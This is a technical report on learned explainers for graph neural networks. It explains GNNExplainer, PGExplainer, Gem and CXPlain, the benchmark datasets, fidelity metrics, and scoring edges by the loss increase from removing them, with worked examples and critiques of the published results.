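# Learned explainers for graph neural networks trained on the loss increase from removing edges

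## Graph neural networks and explanations made of edges

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. Chemists use such networks to predict whether a molecule is toxic, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Other common inputs are citation networks, social networks and maps of protein interactions. The network's prediction usually depends on some edges more than others, but its output does not show which. An explainer is a method that scores the edges by how much the prediction depends on them. This report mainly covers explainers that are themselves neural networks, trained to predict in one pass how much removing each edge would increase the first network's error. Lin, Lan and Li (2021) introduced the central example, Gem, in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*.

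### Message passing

Each node starts with a list of numbers, its feature vector. In a molecule, the vector records the type of atom. In Cora, a standard set of 2,708 documents with 5,429 citation links, the vector records which of 1,433 words occur in the document.

The network then updates every node's vector in rounds, called layers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, divide a layer into three steps. The network first computes a message along each edge from the current vectors of the two nodes at its ends. For each node it then aggregates the incoming messages into a single vector, for instance by adding them up, so that the order of the neighbours makes no difference. Finally it combines this aggregate with the node's own previous vector to produce the new one. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write the whole layer as

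$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}^{(k)}\left(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $k$ and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. Training sets the weights inside these functions, and every node shares them, which is why one network can process graphs of different sizes.

After one layer, a node's vector depends on its immediate neighbours. After two, it also depends on their neighbours, because the first layer has already added information from those nodes to the immediate neighbours' vectors. After $L$ layers, it depends on everything within $L$ steps, or hops. This $L$-hop neighbourhood is the node's computation graph, and an explainer need not consider edges outside it. In a three-layer network, for example, an edge ten hops away cannot have influenced the node's label.

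Some tasks require one label for the whole graph, such as "mutagenic" for a molecule. The network then pools the final vectors of all the nodes into one vector, by summing them or taking the maximum of each entry, and classifies that vector. Every edge can affect the result, so the computation graph is the entire graph.

### How the neighbours are weighted

The most widely used starting point is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016) proposed in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. They write its update with matrices, for all nodes at once. For a single node $i$ it comes to

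$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}}\ h_j^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $i$ after layer $l$, written as a row, $W^{(l)}$ is a trainable weight matrix, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as $\max(0, x)$. The sum includes the node itself, so the node keeps part of its own vector, and its degree $\tilde{d}_i$ is the number of neighbours plus one. The fraction is the degree normalisation, which Kipf and Welling adopted because repeated multiplication by a badly scaled matrix can make the numbers in a deep network explode or vanish. Later papers, including those on GIN and Gem, often describe the GCN as taking the mean of the neighbours, which is only approximately correct. Suppose a node has three neighbours, so $\tilde{d}_i = 4$, and one of them has eight, so $\tilde{d}_j = 9$. That neighbour's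 message gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{36}$, about 0.17, where a plain mean would give it 0.25.

The normalisation matters a good deal for explanations by removal, because deleting one edge changes the weights on others. For example, deleting one of the node's other edges lowers $\tilde{d}_i$ to 3 and raises the weight on the same neighbour to $1/\sqrt{27}$, about 0.19. The normalisation also makes the border of a GCN's computation graph slightly inexact, because the weight of a message from a node at the outermost hop depends on that node's degree, and so on edges one hop further out.

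Two other designs are common in this literature. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu and colleagues sums the neighbours' vectors, so a node with two identical neighbours gets a different result from a node with one such neighbour, whereas a mean would give both nodes the same result. The graph attention network (GAT), introduced in *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017), computes each neighbour's weight from the vectors of the node and that neighbour, then rescales the weights at each node to sum to one.

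### Output and loss

The last layer produces one raw score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores $x_1, \dots, x_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(x_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} \exp(x_k)}$$

The cross-entropy loss for one example is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. If a network gives a molecule a score of 2 for "mutagenic" and 0 for "non-mutagenic", the probability of "mutagenic" is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.881. The loss is then $-\ln 0.881 = 0.127$ if the molecule is mutagenic and $-\ln 0.119 = 2.13$ if it is not. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of these losses over the labelled examples.

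The target network is the trained network whose predictions someone wants to explain. Explanation begins after training ends, and the target's weights stay frozen throughout. The explainer can modify the input graph and record how the output changes.

### What an edge-level explanation is

An edge-level explanation concerns one prediction. The same friendship in a social network may matter a great deal for one person's predicted label and not at all for another's. Ying and colleagues give this as a reason not to use a GAT's attention weights as explanations, since those weights stay the same whichever node's label is being predicted.

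An explanation is either a score for every edge in the computation graph or a small subgraph containing the edges that mattered. Keeping the $K$ highest-scoring edges turns the scores into a subgraph. Lin and colleagues, for example, keep between 5 and 10 edges on artificial graphs and between 15 and 30 on molecules. Starting from scores is practical because a molecule with 31 bonds has $2^{31}$ possible sets of edges, more than two billion, but needs only 31 scores. However, the scores don't capture how edges work in combination.

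Whether the subgraph should be connected depends on the subject. A chemist expects a functional group, which is a connected cluster of atoms, and for such cases Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest connected piece. Lin and colleagues point out that in tissue samples, where the nodes are cells, an explanation often consists of subsets of cells and their interactions, so the subgraph doesn't need to be connected.

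### The datasets

Five datasets turn up again and again.

| Dataset | What gets a label | Size | Edges taken as the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | nodes, 4 classes | one graph, 700 nodes | the "house" motif |
| Tree-Cycles | nodes, 2 classes | one graph, 871 nodes | the six-node cycle |
| BA-2Motifs | graphs, 2 classes | 1,000 graphs of 25 nodes | the house or the five-node cycle |
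| Mutagenicity | graphs, 2 classes | 4,337 molecules | NO₂ and NH₂ groups, with reservations |
| NCI1 | graphs, 2 classes | 4,110 molecules | none agreed |

In the first three, the builders planted a small pattern, or motif, that determines the labels. To make BA-Shapes, Ying and colleagues took a Barabási–Albert graph of 300 nodes, a random graph in which a few nodes have many edges. They attached 80 houses to it, each a square with a triangular roof, and added random edges as noise. A node's class is its position in a house (top, middle or bottom) or "not in a house". Some papers list 4,110 edges because they count each edge in both directions, while *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lists 2,055.

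Tree-Cycles is a binary tree with six-node cycles attached, and each node's label indicates whether it belongs to a cycle. The graph has 871 nodes. A tree that branches eight times has 511, which leaves 360, enough for 60 cycles rather than the 80 given in the published descriptions.

*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), by Luo, Cheng and colleagues, introduced both the BA-2Motifs dataset and the explainer PGExplainer. Half the graphs in the dataset contain a house-shaped motif, and the other half contain a five-node cycle. In the version that *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes, every node starts with the same single feature, the number 1, so only the structure can separate the classes. A three-layer GIN still classified every test graph correctly.

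The molecules in Mutagenicity are labeled with the results of the Ames test, which checks whether a substance causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. *An open source multistep model to predict mutagenicity* traces the 4,337 structures to a paper by Kazius and colleagues. Lin and colleagues call this dataset "Mutag", as Ying and colleagues did before them, and both cite a 1991 paper by Debnath and colleagues. The dataset from that paper, usually written MUTAG, is a different and far smaller one. It has 188 nitro compounds, of which 125 are strongly mutagenic, according to *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph methods in chemistry. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) includes both datasets under separate names. Results reported for Gem on "Mutag" are therefore results on Mutagenicity.

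NCI1 contains compounds screened for activity against non-small cell lung cancer. Lin and colleagues write "lung cancer or ovarian cancer", which confuses it with a related dataset, NCI109. NCI1 is also the hardest of their four datasets. Their target networks, each with three GCN layers, reached an accuracy of 97.1% on Tree-Cycles, 94.1% on BA-Shapes, 88.5% on Mutagenicity and 78.6% on NCI1, so roughly one in five explanations on NCI1 explains a wrong prediction.

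### Judging an explanation

Write $G$ for the computation graph, $S$ for the edges in the explanation, $\hat{y}$ for the class that the target network predicts on $G$, and $p$ for the probability it assigns. Sufficiency is how well the explanation alone reproduces the original output. One measures it by the gap

$$p(\hat{y} \mid G) - p(\hat{y} \mid S)$$

and a gap near zero means high sufficiency. Deletion fidelity is how much the output changes when the explanation's edges are gone:

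$$p(\hat{y} \mid G) - p(\hat{y} \mid G \setminus S)$$

A large value is good here. Some papers replace the probabilities with a count of how often the predicted class stays the same. The names also vary. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey with its own experiments, calls the first quantity Fidelity− and the second Fidelity+. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, use plain "Fidelity" for a version of the first.

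Neither measure is informative unless the explanation's size is limited. As *Zorro* (2021) notes, using the complete input as the explanation earns the top score for deletion fidelity, and it trivially closes the sufficiency gap as well. Comparisons therefore fix the share of edges that an explanation may keep. Both measures also depend on the target network's output for graphs with parts removed, and these graphs may be unlike anything in its training data.

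An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the 2020 survey's experiments on BA-2Motifs, with about 30% of the input kept, PGExplainer had a sufficiency gap of 0.02, against 0.54 for randomly chosen edges, so the edges it picked were almost enough by themselves to reproduce the prediction. But its deletion fidelity was 0.11, against 0.49 for the random choice, which means that removing its edges affected the prediction less than removing random ones.

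Agreement with a motif is a different kind of test because it requires no further output from the target network. The evaluator treats the motif's edges as correct and all others as incorrect, then checks whether the explainer scores the correct ones higher. The usual summary is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge outranks a randomly chosen other edge. This measures whether the explainer recovers the rule used to build the data, but the network may have learned a different rule, or none. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) reports a GAT that classified only 41% of BA-2Motifs graphs correctly, which is worse than chance. An explainer that highlighted the house motif for that network would score well on motif agreement, even though there would be no grounds to believe its explanation.

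For molecules, the motif itself is open to dispute. Ying and colleagues treated carbon rings with NO₂ or NH₂ groups as the known cause of mutagenicity. Luo and colleagues dropped the rings, which occur in both classes, and kept the two groups. Lin and colleagues found NO₂ in 596 mutagenic and 97 non-mutagenic molecules, but NH₂ in 501 mutagenic and 251 non-mutagenic ones, which makes NH₂ a rather weak marker. They also show two molecules in which PGExplainer correctly picked out the NO₂ group, but the target network predicted a low probability of mutagenicity when given only those edges.

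Ying and colleagues use "explanation accuracy" to mean agreement with the planted motif, while Lin and colleagues use it to mean sufficiency, or how often the target network keeps its prediction when given the explanation as input. Scores from the two measures cannot be compared. On BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer gets an AUC of 0.88 against the houses in the 2020 survey, and between 82.4% and 94.1% in the Gem paper, depending on how many edges it may keep.

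## Edge masks fitted by optimisation: GNNExplainer and PGExplainer

Lin and colleagues designed Gem as an alternative to two earlier methods, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. Both produce an edge mask, which assigns every edge of the computation graph a weight between 0 and 1. They use gradient descent to find weights under which a small part of the graph reproduces the target network's prediction. GNNExplainer fits a new mask for every prediction, whereas PGExplainer trains a small network once to produce masks for many graphs.

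### The mutual-information objective

Ying and colleagues, who introduced GNNExplainer, look for the subgraph $G_S$ that carries the most information about the prediction $Y$. Leaving node features aside, they write this as

$$\max_{G_S}\ MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

Here $MI$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, which measures how uncertain a set of class probabilities is. With two classes, the entropy is 0.693 when the network gives each a probability of 0.5, and 0.325 when it gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The term $H(Y)$ is the same for every candidate subgraph because it depends only on the target network, whose weights are frozen. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid G = G_S)$, so the best subgraph is the one on which the network's output is most certain.

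The term "mutual information" is a little loose here, because mutual information averages over all the values that both variables can take, and $G_S$ is one particular graph. A more practical problem is that low entropy doesn't guarantee that the network still predicts the original class. A subgraph to which the network assigns 99% probability of some other class has lower entropy than one to which it assigns 90% probability of the class it originally predicted. In the version they run, Ying and colleagues avoid this by replacing the entropy with a cross-entropy loss, $-\ln P(\hat{y} \mid G_S)$, where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class.

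### From subgraphs to a continuous mask

A computation graph has far too many subgraphs to try them all. Ying and colleagues therefore treat the subgraph as random, with each edge present or absent independently of the others, and look for the edge probabilities that give the lowest expected entropy:

$$\min_{\mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{G_S \sim \mathcal{G}}\ H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

Estimating this expectation would mean running the network on many sampled graphs. They run it once instead, on the average graph, in which each edge has a weight equal to its probability:

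$$\min_{\mathcal{G}}\ H(Y \mid G = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{G}}[G_S])$$

To justify the swap, they assume that the entropy is a convex function of the edge weights and claim that, by Jensen's inequality, the second expression is an upper bound on the first. But for a convex function $f$, Jensen's inequality is $f(\mathbb{E}[X]) \le \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, so the second expression is a lower bound, and minimising it does not guarantee that the first is small.

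The convexity assumption also fails, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, because neural networks are too complex to satisfy it. Suppose a network with two classes gives the predicted class a probability of 0.6 whether a certain edge is present or absent, but 0.99 when the edge has half its normal weight. The entropy is 0.673 for both of the real graphs but only 0.056 for their average, so the fit would settle on a graph that never occurs. Ying and colleagues instead justify the method with experiments, in which the fit, with suitable penalties, often ended in a local minimum that corresponded to a good explanation.

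### Fitting one mask

Each edge gets a parameter $m$, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the graph's adjacency matrix $A_c$, which has a 1 for every edge and a 0 elsewhere, by these weights entry by entry. With the two main penalties written out, the objective is

$$\min_M\ -\ln P(\hat{y} \mid A_c \odot \sigma(M)) + \alpha \sum_e \sigma(m_e) + \beta \sum_e h(\sigma(m_e))$$

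where $h(w) = -w \ln w - (1-w)\ln(1-w)$.

The first penalty keeps the explanation small. Without it, the fit would do little to remove edges that do no harm. Ying and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005, so an edge at full weight adds 0.005 to the objective. A drop in the predicted class's probability from 0.900 to 0.8955 raises the objective by the same amount, so the fit discards edges that contribute less than this. The second penalty is largest at a weight of 0.5 and vanishes at 0 and 1, so it pushes the weights towards 0 or 1.

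Gradient descent then runs for 100 to 300 steps, usually on a computation graph of fewer than 100 nodes. To extract a subgraph, Ying and colleagues raise a threshold on the weights as far as they can while keeping a connected piece of a minimum size. On the artificial datasets, they set this minimum to the size of the planted motif, but a user with a new dataset would not know that size. The minimum affects the subgraphs they draw but not their AUC scores, which they compute directly from the weights.

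Nothing learned in one fit carries over to the next. To explain a whole class of nodes, Ying and colleagues propose choosing a typical node as a reference, aligning the other nodes' explanations with its explanation, and taking the median. They tried this on sets of ten explanations and describe the alignment as difficult because it resembles finding the largest subgraph that several graphs share, which is NP-hard.

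### PGExplainer: one network for many masks

*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* keeps the mutual-information objective but replaces the separate parameter for each edge with the output of a small neural network. The input to this network comes from the target network's embeddings, which are the node vectors after the last layer. For graph classification, the score of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

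$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i ; z_j])$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the embeddings of the two nodes, joined end to end, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is an ordinary network with one hidden layer. For node classification, the input also includes $z_v$, the embedding of the node whose label needs explaining, so an edge's score can differ from one explained node to the next. The sigmoid of $\omega_{ij}$ is the probability $\theta_{ij}$ that the edge belongs to the explanation.

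In the original experiments, each embedding had 20 numbers and the hidden layer had 64 units, so the explainer had about 4,000 trainable weights for node classification, regardless of the graph's size. Each embedding summarises its node's surroundings, so an edge's score reflects more than its two endpoints. But in graph classification, two edges whose endpoints have the same embeddings must get the same score.

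Training requires sampling subgraphs from these probabilities, and this creates a difficulty. A coin flip that keeps or drops an edge has no useful gradient, so gradient descent can't work out how to adjust $\omega_{ij}$. PGExplainer replaces the coin flip with a smooth formula known as the binary concrete distribution:

$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\ln \epsilon - \ln(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

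All the randomness is now in $\epsilon$, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the weight $\hat{e}_{ij}$ changes smoothly with $\omega_{ij}$. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ pushes the weight closer to 0 or 1, like the result of a real coin flip. For example, if $\omega_{ij} = 2$, which means a probability of 0.88, and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the edge's weight is 0.56 at a temperature of 5, 0.64 at 2, and almost exactly 1 at 0.1.

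In each training round, the explainer scores all edges of each training instance and samples $K$ weighted graphs, which the target network then classifies. The training procedure sums the differences between these outputs and the original predictions over all instances, adds size and entropy penalties like those in GNNExplainer, and updates the explainer's weights. After 30 rounds, explaining a new graph takes one pass through the target network to get the embeddings and one through the MLP. PGExplainer is therefore an amortised explainer. The version in PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph neural networks, also requires training before it can explain anything (*torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.PGExplainer*).

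PGExplainer also avoids the faulty step with Jensen's inequality, because it estimates the expectation from samples rather than using the average graph. The two methods also differ in how they compare a subgraph's prediction with the original. GNNExplainer's loss keeps falling as the probability of the predicted class rises, even above its original value. PGExplainer's loss compares the probabilities of all classes with the original ones and is lowest when they match. If the target network originally gave the predicted class a probability of 0.7, a subgraph that also gives 0.7 has a PGExplainer loss of 0.61, while one that gives 0.99 has a loss of 1.39. GNNExplainer's loss is lower for the subgraph that gives 0.99.

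### The original results and later measurements

The original experiments used AUC to measure agreement with planted motifs on four of the datasets described earlier and two others, BA-Community and Tree-Grid. BA-Community consists of two BA-Shapes graphs with different node features, and Tree-Grid is like Tree-Cycles but with 3-by-3 grids instead of cycles. *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, an extended version of the PGExplainer paper by Luo, Zhao and colleagues, repeats the scores and adds training times. The "best simple baseline" below is the highest score among methods that take edge importance from gradients or attention weights.

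| Dataset | Best simple baseline (AUC) | GNNExplainer (AUC) | PGExplainer (AUC) | GNNExplainer, time per explanation | PGExplainer, time per explanation | PGExplainer, training included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.882 | 0.925 | 0.963 | 651 ms | 11 ms | 4.6 s |
| BA-Community | 0.750 | 0.836 | 0.945 | 697 ms | 24 ms | 25.4 s |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.905 | 0.948 | 0.987 | 690 ms | 6 ms | 6.1 s |
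| Tree-Grid | 0.667 | 0.875 | 0.907 | 713 ms | 7 ms | 18.5 s |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.773 | 0.742 | 0.926 | 935 ms | 80 ms | 9.9 s |
| Mutagenicity | 0.783 | 0.727 | 0.873 | 410 ms | 10 ms | 42.6 s |

PGExplainer has the highest AUC on all six datasets. GNNExplainer beats the simple baselines on the four node-classification datasets but loses to them on both graph-classification datasets. The headline figures in the two original papers are somewhat flattering because neither is a lead over the strongest baseline. Ying and colleagues' figure of up to 43.0% is GNNExplainer's lead on Tree-Grid over the weaker of their two baselines; its lead over the stronger one is 31%. The 24.7% improvement reported for PGExplainer is its lead over GNNExplainer on BA-2Motifs, where a gradient baseline did better than GNNExplainer and trailed PGExplainer by about 20%.

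PGExplainer's published speed-ups over GNNExplainer, from 12 to 108 times, exclude training time. If the last column gives the time to train once and then explain one instance, PGExplainer becomes faster overall after about 8 explanations on BA-Shapes and about 107 on Mutagenicity. Explaining a whole dataset would easily exceed these numbers, but GNNExplainer is still faster for a few predictions.

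PGExplainer doesn't need many training examples. The 2020 paper tested it with one to five examples and with 30. The AUC on unseen instances was already fairly good with only a few, and adding more raised it and made it vary less between runs. Most of the penalties mattered little. Without any of them, PGExplainer still did well on every artificial dataset except BA-Community, where the entropy penalty was important.

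Later scores were lower. The 2020 survey gives GNNExplainer an AUC of 0.88 on BA-Shapes, compared with the original 0.925. For BA-2Motifs, Wizwand's *Graph Interpretation on BA-2MOTIFS*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists scores from January 2022 of 0.846 for PGExplainer and 0.674 for GNNExplainer. Both are about 0.07 or 0.08 below the original figures, but PGExplainer's lead is almost unchanged. This suggests that the ranking of the two methods on this dataset is more reliable than the exact scores. The lower scores don't show that the original ones were wrong, because a leaderboard is weak evidence and a different target network can change what there is to explain.

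The conference reviewers of *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* asked for more attention to reproducibility and asked that the paper not call its results "global explanations". The second request was fair, because each mask explains a single prediction and only the network that produces the masks is shared across predictions.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues added a test that doesn't rely on motifs. They removed edges from BA-Shapes and Tree-Grid in order of their scores and measured the target network's accuracy. Accuracy fell faster with PGExplainer's ranking than with GNNExplainer's, so the edges that PGExplainer ranked highest had more effect on the network's predictions. By contrast, the 2020 survey reported poor deletion fidelity for PGExplainer on BA-2Motifs.

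### Preserving the output or measuring the damage

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer fit a mask to find a small set of edges that together are enough to keep the prediction, which is close to sufficiency. The loss increase instead measures how much worse the target network does when one edge is removed and all the others remain. Both original papers explain their objective with the intuition that an edge is important if removing it strongly changes the prediction, but neither objective directly measures the effect of removing an edge.

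Fitted masks and the loss increases from removing single edges give different results when edges can replace one another. Suppose a network gives a molecule a 95% probability of being toxic if at least one of two bonds is present, and 5% if both are missing. Removing either bond alone changes nothing, so both have a loss increase of zero. A mask with a size penalty would keep one bond and drop the other. The mask would then include a bond that is enough for the prediction without showing that the other would also be enough, while the loss increases would identify neither bond.

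If the network needs both bonds, the two approaches agree. For a toxic molecule, removing either bond raises the loss from 0.05 to 3.00, and the mask has to keep both. Ying and colleagues had such cases in mind when they argued for fitting all the weights together. Their example is an edge that matters only because another path completes a cycle with it, so adding up separate contributions can't describe the joint effect.

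GNNExplainer normally explains the class that the target network predicted, while Gem calculates the loss increase using the true class. The two methods therefore use different labels when the network's prediction is wrong.

### Access to the target network

Gradient descent on a mask requires the gradient of the target network's output with respect to each edge weight. GNNExplainer needs these gradients for every explanation. PGExplainer needs them during training, and needs the node embeddings during training and afterwards. Kakkad and colleagues call an explainer "white-box" if it requires a model's parameters, gradients or embeddings, and "black-box" otherwise.

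One of Lin and colleagues' main objections to PGExplainer is that it needs the target network's embeddings, which a user may be unable to get without knowing the model's internal structure. Gem only has to send graphs to the target network and read its outputs, and the network doesn't have to be differentiable. This is an advantage when a company offers a model only through an online interface. It matters much less to researchers explaining a network they trained themselves, because they already have the gradients and embeddings.

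Their other objection, that PGExplainer can't handle tasks without known motifs, is weaker because the training objective makes no use of motifs. They base it on PGExplainer's experiments on Mutagenicity, which left out molecules that lacked NO₂ and NH₂ groups. That restriction comes from scoring the explanations by AUC, which needs a set of correct edges to compare with.

Gem and PGExplainer both train an explainer on many instances. *Parametric Generative Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2024) groups such methods together and notes that they typically train for either mutual information, as PGExplainer does, or causal attribution, as Gem does.

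### Soft and hard masks

A soft mask gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, while a hard mask either keeps an edge or removes it. The main argument for soft masks is that small changes in the weights produce small changes in the output, so gradient descent can adjust all the edges at once and account for their combined effects. With hard masks, the search is over an enormous number of separate subsets of edges.

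The argument against fractional edge weights is that the target network was usually trained only on whole edges. No molecule in Mutagenicity has a bond at 40% strength, so training doesn't determine how the network should respond to one. A weakened message can also still carry information. In a layer that sums its neighbours' vectors, halving a message shrinks it without changing its direction, so later layers may still be able to detect it. An edge with a low weight may therefore contribute more than its weight suggests.

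The entropy penalty reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, particularly in PGExplainer. During training, the temperature falls from 5.0 to 2.0, which is still far from zero. An edge with a probability of 0.98 gets a median weight of only 0.69 at the start and 0.88 at the end. For an edge with a probability of 0.5, nine out of ten sampled weights fall between 0.36 and 0.64 at the start. The 2020 paper reports that high temperatures work well in practice, and that low ones can hinder training because they make the graphs more discrete. But high temperatures also make the sampled graphs less like real ones.

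The final explanation is also usually a hard subgraph of the highest-scoring edges, and neither method's objective tests that subgraph directly. This may explain why PGExplainer's edges failed to reproduce the prediction for the two NO₂ molecules in the Gem paper. These examples don't prove that soft weights were the cause, since a bare NO₂ group is also unlike any molecule in the training data.

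Ying and colleagues treated node features more carefully than edges. Setting a feature to zero may not remove its influence, because zero can be a meaningful value. GNNExplainer therefore replaces masked features with values drawn at random from the data. For edges, it only shrinks the weights.

How much the objection matters depends on the graphs. If the training graphs already had edges of varying strength, fractional weights are familiar to the model. In a citation network with unweighted links, a fractional citation is meaningless, but a graph missing one citation still looks ordinary, so a hard mask that removes few edges is clearly safer. Both kinds of mask are problematic for molecules, since deleting a bond can also leave a chemically implausible structure.

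## The rise in loss as a measure of an edge's contribution

Gem's score for an edge needs neither fractional weights nor gradients. Lin and colleagues run the target network on the intact computation graph, run it again with one edge deleted, and compare the two losses. For an edge $e$ in a computation graph $G$ whose correct class is $y$, the loss increase is

$$\Delta_e = \mathcal{L}(y, f(G \setminus e)) - \mathcal{L}(y, f(G))$$

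where $f$ is the target network and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss function from its training. A positive score means that the network does worse without the edge. With the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p_y$, the formula becomes

$$\Delta_e = \ln \frac{p_y(G)}{p_y(G \setminus e)}$$

The score therefore depends only on the ratio of two probabilities. A score of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means the network gives the correct class twice as much probability with the edge as without it. Calculating the score requires the correct class and the network's probabilities, so it can't be done through an online interface that returns only the predicted class.

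Many explainers score parts of an input by removing them. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 such methods and describes each by how it removes a part of the input, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it turns the measurements into scores. The loss-increase method deletes one edge at a time, keeps all the others in place, and scores the deleted edge by how much the loss on a single example rises.

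### A worked example

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.90 to the correct class of a molecule. Deleting each of three edges in turn changes the probability as follows.

| Edge removed | Probability of the correct class | Loss | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.1054 | – |
| a | 0.60 | 0.5108 | 0.405 |
| b | 0.88 | 0.1278 | 0.022 |
| c | 0.95 | 0.0513 | −0.054 |

Edge a matters most, since the probability falls by a third without it, and edge b hardly matters. Edge c has a negative score because removing it lowers the loss. If the molecule is mutagenic, c might be a bond that is more common in harmless molecules. Edge c is more relevant than b because its effect is more than twice as large, even though sorting the scores from highest to lowest puts c last. In a GCN, the score can also be negative because deleting c raises the weights on neighbouring edges, which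 may carry evidence for the correct class.

Scores have a lower limit but no upper limit. A loss can't fall below zero, so no edge in this molecule can score lower than −0.105, however strongly it counts against the correct class.

### From attentive experts to CXPlain

The score is older than Gem. Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018) introduced it in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, for a network that processes each input feature with a separate small network, called an expert. Attention weights determine how much each expert contributes to the output. Ordinary training does not ensure that these weights reflect importance, and may even put all the weight on one expert. Schwab and colleagues therefore added a second training objective. For each feature, an auxiliary predictor learns to predict the answer from all the experts except that feature's own, while another predictor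 uses all of them. The difference between their errors is the feature's contribution, and the second objective pulls the attention weights towards these contributions. "Granger-causal" refers to a definition from econometrics, under which one variable causes another if knowing the first improves predictions of the second.

This method requires building the model around the explanation. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) removed that requirement by training a second model to explain any trained model without changing the original.

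Training begins with the scores. The target model processes each training example once with all $p$ features and once more for each feature with that feature masked, so $N$ examples take $N(p+1)$ evaluations. For a molecule with 31 bonds, that would be 32. A "feature" can also be a group, such as a block of pixels. Masking means replacing the feature with zero or with its average over the dataset, or, for a word in a sentence, deleting it. Subtracting the intact loss gives one difference per feature, and dividing by the sum turns the differences into shares:

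$$\omega_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_{j} \Delta_j}$$

The explainer then learns to predict these shares from the input alone. Its last layer is a softmax, so its outputs $\hat{a}_i$ are positive and add up to one. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the training examples. For one example it is

$$\text{KL}(\omega, \hat{a}) = \sum_i \omega_i \ln \frac{\omega_i}{\hat{a}_i}$$

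and it is zero when the explainer predicts every share exactly.

Replacing the auxiliary predictors with masking changed what the score measures. An auxiliary predictor is trained without the feature, so its error reflects how much information the feature adds to the rest. The frozen model in CXPlain was trained with every feature present and isn't retrained when one is masked, so its loss increase reflects how much that particular model relies on the feature. This is more useful for explaining a trained model, but the increase also includes any error caused by the masked input being unlike the training data. Both points also apply to Gem's scores.

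The amount of confusion depends on what replaces the missing feature. CXPlain's developers recommend zeros in the software's documentation as the usual default for images and tables. In the reviews of *CXPlain* (2019) that NeurIPS published, one reviewer asked why a zero or an average should be meaningful at all. This objection applies less to edges, because a zero in the adjacency matrix already means that there is no edge.

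Schwab and colleagues compare their score with Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features. Their score requires computation that grows linearly with the number of features, rather than factorially, because it removes features one at a time. They instead attribute this difference to their score measuring reductions in the model's error, whereas Shapley values measure contributions to its output. But a method can measure the loss and still average over subsets, as does LossSHAP, one of the methods that Covert and colleagues list.

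### CXPlain's tests on images

Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain mainly on two image classifiers. One distinguished handwritten 8s from 3s in the MNIST dataset with 99.85% accuracy, and the other distinguished gorillas from zebras in ImageNet photographs with 96.73% accuracy. They divided every image into a grid of 14 by 14 blocks, so scoring the blocks of one training image took 197 evaluations of the classifier.

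The CXPlain paper compared explainers on 100 test images from each of two datasets, one of digits and one of animals. It masked the pixels that each explainer ranked highest (the top 10% for digits and the top 30% for animals) and measured how far the log odds of the classifier's output, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, fell. A larger fall counted as a better explanation. On the digits, CXPlain was about as good as DeepSHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values using the internals of a neural network. On the animals, it did significantly better than the strongest competitor, LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of an image.

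The explainer's architecture also mattered. On the digits, a U-net, a network designed to divide images into regions, gave significantly better explanations than a plain multilayer perceptron. This result supports Gem's use of a graph network to explain a graph network, but only by analogy.

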